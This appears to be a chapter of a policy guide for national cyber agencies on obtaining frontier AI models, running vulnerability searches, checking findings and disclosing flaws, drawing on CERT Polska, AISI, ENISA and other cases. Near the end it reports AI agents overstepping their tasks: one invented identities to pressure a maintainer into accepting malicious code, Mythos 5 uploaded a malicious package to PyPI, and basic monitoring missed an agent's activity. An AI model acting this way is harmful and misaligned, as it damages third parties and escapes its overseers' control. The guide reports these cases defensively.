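Anthropic said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of US states and to large infrastructure operators. They could use the help to scan and patch code, respond to incidents or stage authorised attacks on their own systems. Anthropic did not say how many had accepted. The programme is starting with a small group of providers to find out what works. The three docbadge volunteers would gain more from another part of the announcement, a free scanning service for open-source projects that opt in. Each report includes a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and a suggested patch. Anthropic set up the service after some projects asked for all the model's findings, including unreviewed ones, so the reports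 arrive sooner but may be wrong.

Joint exercises let both sides practise before an emergency. On 27 April the US Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario. The exercise aimed to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the US Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

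A briefing before release is the least burdensome option for the developer and gives the agency time to prepare, but the agency can't use a briefing to search code. Anthropic was briefing CISA on Mythos Preview in early April, but CISA reportedly didn't get the full model until June.

### NATO and OpenAI

OpenAI provides NATO with training and access to its cyber models. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's own networks, gives NATO's core institutions this access through Daybreak. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that the alliance uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Member states remain responsible for their national networks.

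The two sides had discussed a broader arrangement. In March, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was considering a contract to put its AI on all of NATO's unclassified networks, according to *OpenAI Considering Contract for NATO Unclassified Networks*, from the news aggregator AInauten. It is unclear whether the Daybreak work grew out of that proposal.

OpenAI described the work on 17 November in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, which put NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month. For comparison, AISI capped each of its first attempts to take over a simulated company network with Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, so 300 billion would be enough for 3,000 attempts of that length a month. But the figure is a maximum, and EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not specify the period. OpenAI also counted "raw" tokens, which probably include the same code each time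 a model rereads it.

Heavy use doesn't show that NATO has become safer. The repaired flaws that OpenAI cited came from ENISA and Poland's response team, not from NATO. Dylan Browne, NCIA's general manager, said data on token use would "help us optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". NATO therefore seems to be using the arrangement partly to find out what to buy and from whom, which is sensible for a customer that has reportedly also joined Glasswing.

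OpenAI also took part in Crossed Swords, an exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training institution that supports the alliance. The exercise took place in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November, according to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries attended.

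In a new part of the training, participants used Daybreak to build AI agents for cyber operations, then deployed and evaluated them. Participants worked alongside the agents, and the organisers stressed human oversight. Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped NATO operators.

Crossed Swords also trains people to attack. Kovacs describes it as offensive cyber operations training (*NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, 2026), and Dall and Hladky, two organisers of the 2025 exercise, wrote that it prepares military commanders to manage both offensive and defensive capabilities (*Exercise Crossed Swords*, 2025). OpenAI presents Daybreak as a programme for "trusted defenders" doing authorised work. An attack on a practice network can meet that description if the network's owner has agreed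 to it, and defenders learn a good deal from staging one. The same lesson would help someone planning a real operation. It is unclear which version of its models OpenAI supplied or what it let participants do.

### The token bill

Developers usually charge per million tokens, with a higher price for output (the text a model writes) than for input (the text it reads). At 300 billion tokens a month, each $1 increase in the average price per million adds $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million a year.

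Nobody has published what NATO pays or how its tokens divide between input and output. The table below uses assumed prices, not OpenAI's. It mostly assumes that 90% of tokens are input, because a model searching for flaws reads far more code than it writes and often rereads it at each step.

| Assumed price per million tokens (input / output) | Share of input | Average price per million | Cost per month | Cost per year |
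|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 / $5 | 90% | $1.40 | $420,000 | $5.0 million |
| $5 / $25 | 90% | $7.00 | $2.1 million | $25.2 million |
| $5 / $25, with a 90% discount on four-fifths of the input | 90% | $3.76 | $1.1 million | $13.5 million |
| $5 / $25 | 50% | $15.00 | $4.5 million | $54 million |
| $25 / $125 | 90% | $35.00 | $10.5 million | $126 million |

Suppliers commonly offer the discount in the third row, which applies to text that a model has recently processed. It nearly halves the bill, so an agency should ask about it before comparing suppliers. The split between input and output affects the bill even more, and an agency can learn it only by running a trial.

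NATO's annual spending on cyber defence has grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026). If that means $200 million to $900 million, a bill of $25.2 million would be 3% to 13% of it. The real bill is probably lower, because 300 billion tokens was the peak and a customer this large can negotiate. NATO may have paid nothing so far, since Johnson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have started programmes that give businesses and governments their technology free for defence.

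A smaller agency can save money by using a cheaper model for most of its work. OpenAI's August call for collective action recommends "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and the most advanced models for the hardest problems. Suppose an agency gives 80% of its tokens to the $1 / $5 model in the table and the rest to the $5 / $25 model, again with 90% input. For 300 billion tokens, it would pay $756,000 a month instead of $2.1 million. But in the code it gave to the cheaper model, it would miss any flaw that only the stronger model could have found.

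### Clauses an agreement must settle

The texts of the agreements with NATO and ENISA are not public, so outsiders don't know how long the developer keeps the data, who is liable for damage, or how much notice the customer gets before losing access. The developers' published rules for applicants mainly cover permitted use and answer only some of these questions.

The permitted-use clause has to cover people and systems as well as tasks. OpenAI prohibits sharing Daybreak access outside the approved organisation, a rule that is hard to apply to an alliance. More than 40 countries sent people to Crossed Swords, and NATO has 32 members, so some participants came from outside the alliance. OpenAI must have approved them in some way, and an agency that trains with foreign partners needs the same permission in writing.

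The clause should also state who decides when the two sides read it differently. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat* reports that Anthropic wanted a say in what counted as appropriate use, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude as it wished, and the contract ended. A joint committee could settle ordinary disputes, but it would not have settled that one, because the two sides disagreed on the principle of who should decide.

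The agreement should set a separate retention period for each kind of record, because the agency's instructions, the code it submits, the model's answers and the account's login history carry different risks. For example, the developer can safely keep a login history for much longer than a working exploit. The agency should also prohibit the use of its code or findings to train later models, which might reproduce them for other customers.

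Ownership of findings becomes a practical problem as soon as a tester finds a flaw. Suppose the tester who works for ANSSI finds the docbadge flaw with an American company's model. If the company sees the flaw in its records and warns the maintainers itself, the agency loses control of the timing. If the agreement forbids the company to act, the company's staff know that hospitals are running vulnerable software and can't tell anyone. A workable clause would give the agency ownership of the findings and a fixed period to report them, after which the company could report them itself. Anthropic already requires approved users doing independent research to end it with coordinated disclosure, so an agency that accepts those terms for such research gives up the option of keeping a flaw secret.

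Liability matters because a model can cause damage even when its user follows the rules, as AISI's tests of Mythos 5 showed. If an agency's test brought down a hospital's record system, the hospital would seek compensation from the agency, which would then seek it from the developer. Software companies usually cap what they owe in such cases. The agency might negotiate a higher cap for harm that the model causes by ignoring instructions, and it should accept responsibility for its own mistakes, such as leaving the test machine connected to the internet.

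The price clause should set a monthly spending limit and specify what happens when the agency reaches it. Agents that run for hours use unpredictable amounts of text, and cutting off access at the limit could interrupt an investigation during an attack. The agency also needs to know the price of the next model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so a discount tied to one version would soon have been useless.

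Notice before withdrawal is the hardest clause for a developer to promise. It can agree to give 90 days' notice before retiring a model, but its government may restrict access without warning. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that even parts of the NSA had lost the model.

The agency can at least secure the right to keep its own records and tools, so that it can finish open cases with another model. NATO has started to worry about dependence on civilian technology in general. The day after OpenAI's announcement, it held its annual Cyber Defence Conference with industry leaders to discuss how to keep digital services running when the alliance needs them most (NATO, 2026). Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, urged participants to practise "surge support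 and continuity" realistically (*NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

### Contract, memorandum or standard terms

An agency can put these clauses into a contract, sign a looser memorandum of understanding, or accept the developer's standard terms. The table lists the usual features of each, though individual agreements can differ.

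| | Contract | Memorandum of understanding | Developer's standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds both sides | Usually states intentions only | Bind both sides, in the developer's wording |
| Changes | Both sides must agree | Either side can usually leave | The developer can usually make them alone |
| Time needed | Months, longer with a public tender | Weeks | Days, plus vetting |
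| Best use | Regular work on sensitive systems | Briefings, exercises and joint research | A trial on public code |

Standard terms are the quickest to accept but give an agency the least protection against later changes. Anthropic has rewritten the rules of its Cyber Verification Program at least twice since the start of October. Both changes may have helped applicants, but an agency that had planned around the old rules had no say in changing them.

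A memorandum suits work in which no sensitive code changes hands. It gives officials on both sides a reason to keep meeting, and an agency can publish it without revealing anything about its networks. It is a poor basis for daily defence because the agency usually has no remedy if the developer stops supplying the model. A new partnership could reasonably follow NATO's approach of measuring use before making procurement decisions. The agency could start by using the model on open-source code under standard terms, then negotiate a contract once it knows how many tokens it needs.

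### Where the model runs

Running the model in the developer's own cloud is easiest for both sides. The agency needs no special hardware and can use new versions as soon as the developer gives it access. The developer keeps its safeguards in place, watches for misuse and can close a stolen account at once. But the agency has to send every file it wants to examine with the model to the company's servers, which are often in another country.

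An agency can keep more of the work in a place it already trusts by using a government cloud, a separate set of data centres that a commercial provider runs under a government's security rules. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that in September Microsoft offered select agencies and partners a preview of MDASH in its government cloud. MDASH uses teams of AI agents to find software flaws and then tests whether attackers could exploit them. A US agency that already keeps its code in that cloud would not have to send it to a new company.

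This protects an agency from outsiders more than from the provider. The agency still has to ask whether the cloud provider keeps the session records and whether the model's developer can see them too. Foreign agencies face a further risk because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a US provider to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. Using a data centre in Frankfurt doesn't remove that risk if an American company holds the encryption keys.

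If the model runs on an isolated network, with no connection to the internet, the code and the findings stay inside, and a model that goes beyond its task can't reach a third party's server. Governments have some experience with suppliers on closed networks. OpenAI announced early in the year that it would supply AI on the US Defense Department's classified networks, according to AInauten.

Isolation is expensive because the agency must buy or rent enough specialised computers to run a large model, employ people to maintain them, and carry in each new version by a controlled route. The developer has to put a copy of its most valuable product on machines it can't watch, and anyone who stole that copy could run it without any limits. Developers may accept that risk for their own country's defence ministry but not for a smaller ally. An ally that did get a copy would have a model that nobody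 could switch off from abroad, which the other arrangements don't offer.

### Who may see the logs

A session's log records what the user asked, what the model read and did, and what it answered. For the docbadge search, it would hold the code that handles authors' names, the overlong name that crashed the program, a working exploit and the finished report. Anyone who read it could attack the tax authority before the maintainers knew about the flaw. If an agency searched hundreds of programs, its logs would describe many ways to break into its own country's systems.

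The developer has good reason to want that record. A request for an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a tester or from a criminal using the tester's stolen password, and often only the pattern of requests over time shows the difference. A single request to test a server can be harmless, but a week of requests about the same foreign ministry would be hard to explain as defence. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan makes "Preserving visibility and control in deployment" one of its five pillars. If a developer gave up that visibility for every government that asked, it would have to take each one's word that it was using the model only for defence.

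Deleting full logs after a short period, such as 30 days, is the easiest compromise to write down, and it limits how many unfixed flaws a thief could take at once. But the docbadge volunteers needed 40 days to release their fix, so the log would still have existed for most of the time the flaw was unfixed. The developer would also lose the evidence of any misuse spread over several months.

The developer could use software to scan the logs and show its staff only the sessions that look suspicious. This works well for ordinary customers, but for a cyber agency it tends to pick out the wrong sessions. Such software looks for exploit writing, so staff would see the agency's most sensitive work. If the developer loosened the filter for vetted agencies, the looser filter would also apply to anyone who took over an agency's account.

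Alternatively, the agency could store the logs and let the developer inspect them on request, perhaps through employees with a security clearance. The code would stay under the agency's control, and the developer could still investigate an alarm. But the developer would have to trust the agency to hand over evidence against itself. That seems reasonable with a purely defensive body such as ANSSI and harder with a signals intelligence agency, which has more to hide and more uses for an exploit. Finding enough cleared employees abroad would also take time and money.

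Encrypting the stored logs with keys that only the agency holds prevents a thief who copies them from reading them. It doesn't protect the code during processing, because the model generally has to process it in readable form on the developer's systems. The developer also can't search the encrypted logs for misuse without the agency's help.

An agency could avoid part of the conflict by dividing its work. It would use a model in the developer's cloud to examine open-source software such as docbadge, because the code is already public and the agency plans to report any flaw soon. For the tax authority's own portal, it would use a model on an isolated network. The agency would have to maintain two systems, and might have to use an older or weaker model on its most sensitive code. For a defensive agency starting out, this still looks like the best arrangement, together with a rule that the developer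 deletes the details of each flaw once the agency has reported it. It would suit an intelligence agency less well, because even its choice of which open-source library to examine could reveal whom it was interested in.

### Why US agencies stalled in June 2026

An agency may have a willing supplier but lack permission from its own government. President Trump directed federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's services, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In April, ASIS International reported that a federal court in California had put the label on hold, but litigation over it continued into the autumn. Many agencies wanted the company's new model but had been told to stop using its products.

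CISA might have resolved this. According to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026), the agency would normally take a leading role in working out how a model like Mythos could help critical infrastructure operators. But it was short of staff, and by April the president's nominee to run it had waited more than a year for the Senate to act.

In June, agencies complained that they lacked clear guidance on how to get Mythos and how to use it on their networks, Kelley and DiMolfetta reported. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, the second version of their story, reported that the White House stayed silent after its attempt to ban Anthropic's products failed, even as agencies pressed for the tools (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

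The decision about CISA itself was also confused. On 11 June, Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were considering whether CISA should use the model to scan other federal agencies' networks. According to DiMolfetta, CISA got the model at about the same time, apparently before officials had decided how the agency should use it.

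A plan for CISA to scan other agencies would have raised questions that a supply agreement with Anthropic couldn't answer: whether CISA needed each agency's consent, whether agencies could refuse to hand over sensitive code, and who would pay for the tokens. The most awkward question was who would have to repair the flaws CISA found. If a scan turned up 200 flaws in another department's systems, that department's staff would have to fix them without having asked for the scan or budgeted for the repairs. A government that wants its cyber agency to start work on the day access arrives has to answer these questions while it is still negotiating with the developer.

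## Finding flaws with the model and checking that they are real

Once an agency has a model and permission to use it, the model reports suspected flaws quickly, and people spend most of their time checking which ones are real. The agency has to choose the software, get authority to test it, run the model, remove duplicates and false reports, reproduce each remaining flaw and rate its severity. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, has described this work in the most detail. It used OpenAI's models to find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment.

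### Choosing the software and getting authority

A person has to choose what the model searches, because the choice depends on facts that aren't in the code, such as who uses the software and whether anyone still maintains it. The docbadge library is a good target because it opens files that strangers upload, hospitals depend on it, and three volunteers can still release a fix. Britain's NCSC advises organisations to ask before starting what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. An agency with hundreds of known flaws still unpatched may gain more from fixing those.

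The permission an agency needs depends on whose systems it will test. Our tester can install docbadge on her own machine and attack it there, because its open-source licence lets anyone run and study the code. To attack the tax authority's portal, she needs written permission from the tax authority and perhaps from the company that hosts the portal. Licences for commercial products often restrict reverse engineering, so the agency's lawyers should read them first. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) also advises checking laws, policies and standards before sending source code to a hosted model.

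Someone with authority over the target should sign a short document that lists the systems, the dates and the permitted actions. It should also name a person who can stop the test at any hour, because an AI agent may keep running after the staff go home.

### Running the model

Staff have to set up a safe environment before they give the model a task. NCSC New Zealand recommends an isolated environment, preferably one for testing or development, and an account with only the permissions the model needs. CERT Polska built a laboratory of MikroTik machines cut off from other networks, and gave the model rules for safe testing and documentation of the machines' architecture. CERT Polska used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it got through an OpenAI programme for government agencies, according to its *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update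 recommended* (2026).

The researchers chose which parts of RouterOS to search and supervised the agent. The agent created and restored test machines, compared software versions, read internet standards, compiled code and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. In one approach that worked particularly well, the team treated each protocol as a series of stages and checked what happened when a connection skipped, repeated or reordered them. One of the six flaws fits this pattern. A service for measuring connection speed let a stranger's connection enter a state that should require logging in, and an attacker could then read parts of the router's memory or make it restart.

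Finding these flaws took more than a single instruction to the model. CERT Polska found that the most work went into preparing useful background on RouterOS, designing the laboratory, choosing where to look and verifying the results. Its formal notice credits the discoveries to one researcher, Sławomir Rozbicki (CERT Polska, 2026), so a small team can do such work if it includes someone who knows the product well.

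### Removing duplicates and false reports

A model often reports one mistake several times. On docbadge, it might file separate reports for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations, although all three come from the same missing length check. Staff should group reports by the line of code that needs to change, so that the maintainers get one report for each fix.

False reports take more time to remove. AISI found this when it spent two weeks searching a test copy of its own cloud research platform for flaws. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares the three methods AISI used. In the simplest, a coding agent read the source code and reported what looked wrong. This needed almost no preparation and produced the most "high" and "critical" reports, but an experienced engineer judged many of them less serious than the model claimed, or impossible to exploit. Some described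 deliberate design choices. For others, the code had a protection elsewhere that the model hadn't checked. Senior engineers spent so long sorting these reports that this method took the most staff hours of the three.

AISI also gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access and let it attack the platform. In another test, a security researcher steered a model and approved each action. Both methods took more preparation and gave clearer results. They uncovered a five-step attack that could give an ordinary user access to other people's data. One model found it for under £150 in tokens.

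A second model can do some of the filtering, and AISI used one for some reports. The final decision should still go to someone who knows the code and can recognise when an apparent flaw is deliberate. The agency should keep every rejected report, with the reason for rejecting it, so that it can work out its false-alarm rate and reopen a report if another flaw later makes the reported behaviour dangerous.

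### Reproducing the flaw

CERT Polska accepted a finding only after its staff had confirmed it on a real RouterOS system, run control tests and repeated the result on a clean machine. A control test checks that the supposed cause produces the effect. After an overlong author's name had crashed docbadge, for example, the tester would open the same document with a short name. If docbadge crashed again, something else would be wrong, perhaps with the test machine. Repeating the test on a clean machine rules out damage left by earlier attempts.

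Control tests matter even more when a flaw causes no crash. In another RouterOS flaw, SSH, the service administrators use to log in remotely, compared only part of a user's login key with the key on file. An attacker who knew the username and that part, which is public, could make a different key containing it and get in. A tester could confirm the flaw by logging in with such a forged key. As a control, she would try a key without the matching part. If the router accepted that too, it might be letting everyone in, and the first login would not show that it compared only part of the key.

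By the time CERT Polska published its findings, attackers had been combining two of the six flaws since at least 2 September to take over devices without logging in. CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's patches stopped the attacks. This is better evidence than most agencies will have that a finding was real and worth the effort.

### Rating severity

CERT Polska reported scores of 9.2 for the SSH key flaw and a second SSH flaw on CVSS, the usual severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10. The second flaw let an attacker take full administrative control by using a specially written username. Even with a high score, an agency still has to work out who is in danger. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with SSH reachable on 5 September, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik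 devices without authentication*. Shadowserver didn't check how many of them were vulnerable.

For each flaw, a person should check whether an outsider can reach it and what they would gain. Suppose the tax authority's portal cuts authors' names to 100 characters before passing a document to docbadge, so nobody can use the flaw against the portal even though it is real. A hospital system without that limit would still be open to attack, so the tester should report the flaw with a different level of urgency for each organisation.

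ENISA (2026) warns that attackers can chain low-risk flaws into a working exploit, so staff can no longer treat these flaws as harmless. AISI's five-step attack illustrates why an agency should look at its low-rated findings together before putting them aside.

### The UK hackathons

Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran weekly hackathons in which teams used AI models to search public government code for flaws, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. The centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month. Departments had reviewed this code before publishing it, so they could send it to model providers with little further checking.

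Teams built their own tools. One ran each project through six AI stages, each challenging the one before, and a team member then checked every line and dealt with the false reports. Another ran ordinary scanners first and gave the model their results as leads. A third department turned lessons from an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions for Claude. The Centre does not name the models behind the findings, but it concluded that many leading models scan code about equally well when people organise the work properly.

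One critical flaw was in an automated process that ran whenever someone commented on a proposed code change. An outsider could hide commands in a comment, and the process would run them on the machine that handled the code. This could have exposed secret keys and let the attacker alter the project. The flaw wouldn't have caused a crash, so finding it is encouraging for agencies that need to search more than memory-handling code.

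Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected in other ways, but the Centre does not say how many. Departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that attackers had used any of the 407. The Centre spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. If checking each finding took two hours at £50 an hour, staff time would have cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens.

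### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

ENISA and CERT-EU reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Zorz reports that maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them. Fox and Lion relayed an account in The Defiant that the review covered source code, not live applications. A confirmed issue is therefore a real fault in the code, but an attacker may not be able to reach it in an installed system.

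Since 95% of 88 is 83.6, the maintainers must have confirmed 84 issues and rejected 4. This result is impressive, especially because the maintainers knew the code and had every reason to reject bad reports. But it covers only the reports they assessed, after any filtering by the two agencies. The table shows how much lower the models' raw performance could have been if every report the agencies dropped was false.

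| Raw reports (assumed) | Dropped before maintainers saw them | Assessed by maintainers | Confirmed | False share of raw reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 0 | 88 | 84 | 5% |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 84 | 58% |
| 500 | 412 | 88 | 84 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 912 | 88 | 84 | 92% |

Every row has the same 95% confirmation rate. The differences between rows hardly matter to a maintainer, because nearly all of the 88 reports were worth reading, but they matter a great deal to an agency planning its staffing, because in the last row its own people would have had to reject more than 900 reports.

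The confirmation rate also doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed. The models found 84% of the flaws if the 27 projects contained 100, but only about 8% if they contained 1,000. An agency can roughly estimate its own miss rate by planting flaws in a private copy of a program and counting how many the model finds. Old versions with publicly known flaws are easier to obtain, but the model's training data may have included descriptions of those flaws.

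ENISA has also used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. It is unclear whether these were among the 84.

### Using more than one model

Models that perform about equally well can still find different flaws. In November the security firm Echo gave the same code from three widely used open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, using the same search framework and checks for each. According to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), the models produced 446 reports, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false reports, documented behaviour and flaws that nobody could reach.

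Of the 121 issues, only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 by just one. The models therefore made 143 finds in total (3 + 40 + 100), an average of about 48 each. An agency that relied on one of these models would, on average, have missed about 60% of the issues the three found together.

The three probably missed many issues as well, since searches that overlap so little usually do. Ecologists estimate how many species a survey missed by comparing the number found in only one sample with the number found in exactly two. Here, only one of the three found 100 of the issues, and exactly two found another 20. The ecologists' usual formula for three samples therefore gives two-thirds of 100² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 167 missed issues. Adding the 121 issues found brings the total to roughly 290. The estimate is rough, and it would be too high if many of the 100 issues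 found by only one of the three turned out not to be real flaws.

Agreement between models is therefore a poor test of whether a flaw is real, and reproducing the flaw is a much better one. An agency that kept only the issues that at least two models reported would have discarded 100 of Echo's 121.

The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing showed that its severity was low. Across all the issues, the models rated 45% high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation. GLM-5.3 was the least reliable at identifying what an attacker could exploit.

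Mythos produced the most validated findings but cost $303 to run, compared with $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. Running both cheaper models alongside Mythos would have raised the token bill by only 17%, but the extra reports would have cost more in staff time.

Echo has a commercial interest in these results. Its co-founder Eylam Milner concluded that defenders also need to validate findings, test patches and deliver fixes continuously, which is work that security companies sell. Nobody else can repeat the test yet, because Echo is still disclosing the flaws and hasn't named the three projects. Some of the difference between models may also be chance, since one model can find different flaws on a second run. Before paying another supplier, an agency should run its existing model twice on the same code and compare the results. If a second model adds more flaws than a second run does,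 the agency should use both models on its most exposed software.

### American results from unnamed officials

The United States has probably used these models on more government code than any European country, but it has published much less about the results. Two of the three unnamed people who told Reuters about CISA's audit of government code said the audit had already found a large number of vulnerabilities. Reuters couldn't establish how much code CISA had searched, or what kinds of flaws it had found and how serious they were. It is also unclear whether the "large number" refers to the model's raw reports or to flaws that staff had confirmed.

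One unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that intelligence agencies were running the model against their own systems to look for weaknesses. The official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws in that time, and nobody has claimed that an outsider broke in.

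Both accounts are plausible, given what AISI and the British departments found in their own systems. But an agency can't use them to estimate how many flaws it would find or how many staff it would need.

### How the work goes wrong

False flaws can spread widely when people pass on a model's reports without testing them. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository, yet they reached the US government's official vulnerability database (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). A CVE number therefore doesn't prove that anyone has reproduced the flaw. Staff can often spot a false report because it names a function that doesn't exist or its supplied test has no effect on a clean machine. A manager should worry if staff can't produce a working test for a finding they want to send out.

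Bad reports take up time that maintainers don't have. The volunteer-run project cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped accepting reports through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). ENISA has since heard from industry that AI-generated reports have become much better. This makes careful checking more valuable, because a maintainer who receives mostly real reports needs to know which flaws to fix first.

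Flaws that no attacker can reach are harder to spot, because the code does contain a mistake. The signs are that maintainers keep replying that another check already blocks the attack, or that severity ratings keep falling after testing, as they did for Echo. The remedy is to require evidence of a route from something an attacker controls, such as an uploaded document, to the faulty line. Without that evidence, the agency can still report the mistake as a suggested code improvement, but shouldn't call it urgent.

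The most harmful failure is testing a system whose owner never agreed to it. In one AISI test, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, during an evaluation that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Nobody had asked for either action, so a signed list of permitted targets would not have prevented them. The agency also has to block the model's access to every system outside that list.

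An agency shouldn't count on ordinary security alarms to detect a failure of the block. During AISI's search of its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, though a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected network traffic. Before the real work starts, the agency can test its monitoring by having a staff member try to reach a forbidden address from the test machine. If nobody calls to ask about the attempt, the agency isn't ready to run the model.

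## Reporting flaws to vendors, other agencies and allies

Once the tester has reproduced the docbadge flaw on a clean machine, she has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. Each person she tells can help protect someone, but could also leak the flaw before the three maintainers release a fix. If her agency uses a model heavily, it will soon face the same decision for hundreds of flaws at once.

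### Whom to tell first

The tester should usually tell the maintainers first, because only they can fix docbadge for all its users. They need the full report, including the test document and any patch the model drafted. If they don't answer, the tester can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government funds. Anyone can report a flaw to it through its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, even under a pseudonym. A coordinator also helps when several companies have copied the same faulty code, because someone has to persuade them to release their fixes on the same day.

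CISA also coordinates reports. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, its analysts check that a reported flaw exists and compare it with earlier reports, then work with the vendor to study the risk and develop a fix.

The order changes when attackers are already using the flaw, as they were with two of the RouterOS flaws that CERT Polska found. Keeping the flaw secret then mostly leaves victims uninformed, so the agency should warn operators at once and tell them how to reduce the risk until a patch arrives. If the flaw is in the tax authority's own portal, the authority is both the vendor and the only user, and hardly anyone else needs the details.

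### How long to wait

CERT/CC has long given vendors 45 days before it publishes a flaw, half the common 90-day deadline. The docbadge volunteers released their fix on day 40 and would have met either deadline. They could not have met either if the tester had sent them 30 flaws at once, since even a 90-day deadline would have required a fix every three days. An agency that finds many flaws in one project should agree with the maintainers on the order in which to fix them and start the deadlines one after another.

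Waiting is risky because someone else may find the same flaw. In Echo's comparison of three models, each model found about 16% of the issues that another had found. As a rough estimate, a single rival using a different model would therefore find about one in six of the agency's flaws. The risk is higher for popular software, which many people search repeatedly, so a browser flaw deserves a shorter deadline than a flaw in an obscure library.

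Once the fix is released, the hospitals need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agency can tell the hospitals a few days ahead that an urgent update is coming, without naming docbadge, so that someone is on duty to install it.

### What to tell others before a patch exists

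Few recipients need the whole report. The table shows what each could do with the docbadge flaw before the fix.

| Recipient | What it could do before the fix | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Write the fix | Everything |
| Tax authority and hospitals | Shorten authors' names before docbadge reads them | The workaround |
| Other agencies of the same government | Find copies of docbadge and watch for attacks | The product's name and a detection rule |
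| Allied cyber agencies | Do the same in their own countries | The same, with limits on passing it on |
| General public | Very little | Nothing yet |

Even a partial warning reveals something about the flaw. If a rule raises an alarm when an author's name exceeds 256 characters, any competent reader of the rule can work out where to look. The agency can hide the rule inside a monitoring product it controls, but then the recipients have to trust an alarm they can't inspect.

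Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the flaw before the fix, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 recipients, 40% with 50, and 87% with 200. The benefit of warning more organisations grows more slowly, because the first few recipients can be those that run docbadge on exposed servers, while the two-hundredth may not run it at all. The agency should tell only organisations that can act on the warning.

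### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

The United States has tried to organise these choices centrally. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told the Treasury to work with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) stated that the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank flaws.

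*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies three groups of participants in the order. AI companies, or others using their models, search for flaws. Software companies write the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure install them.

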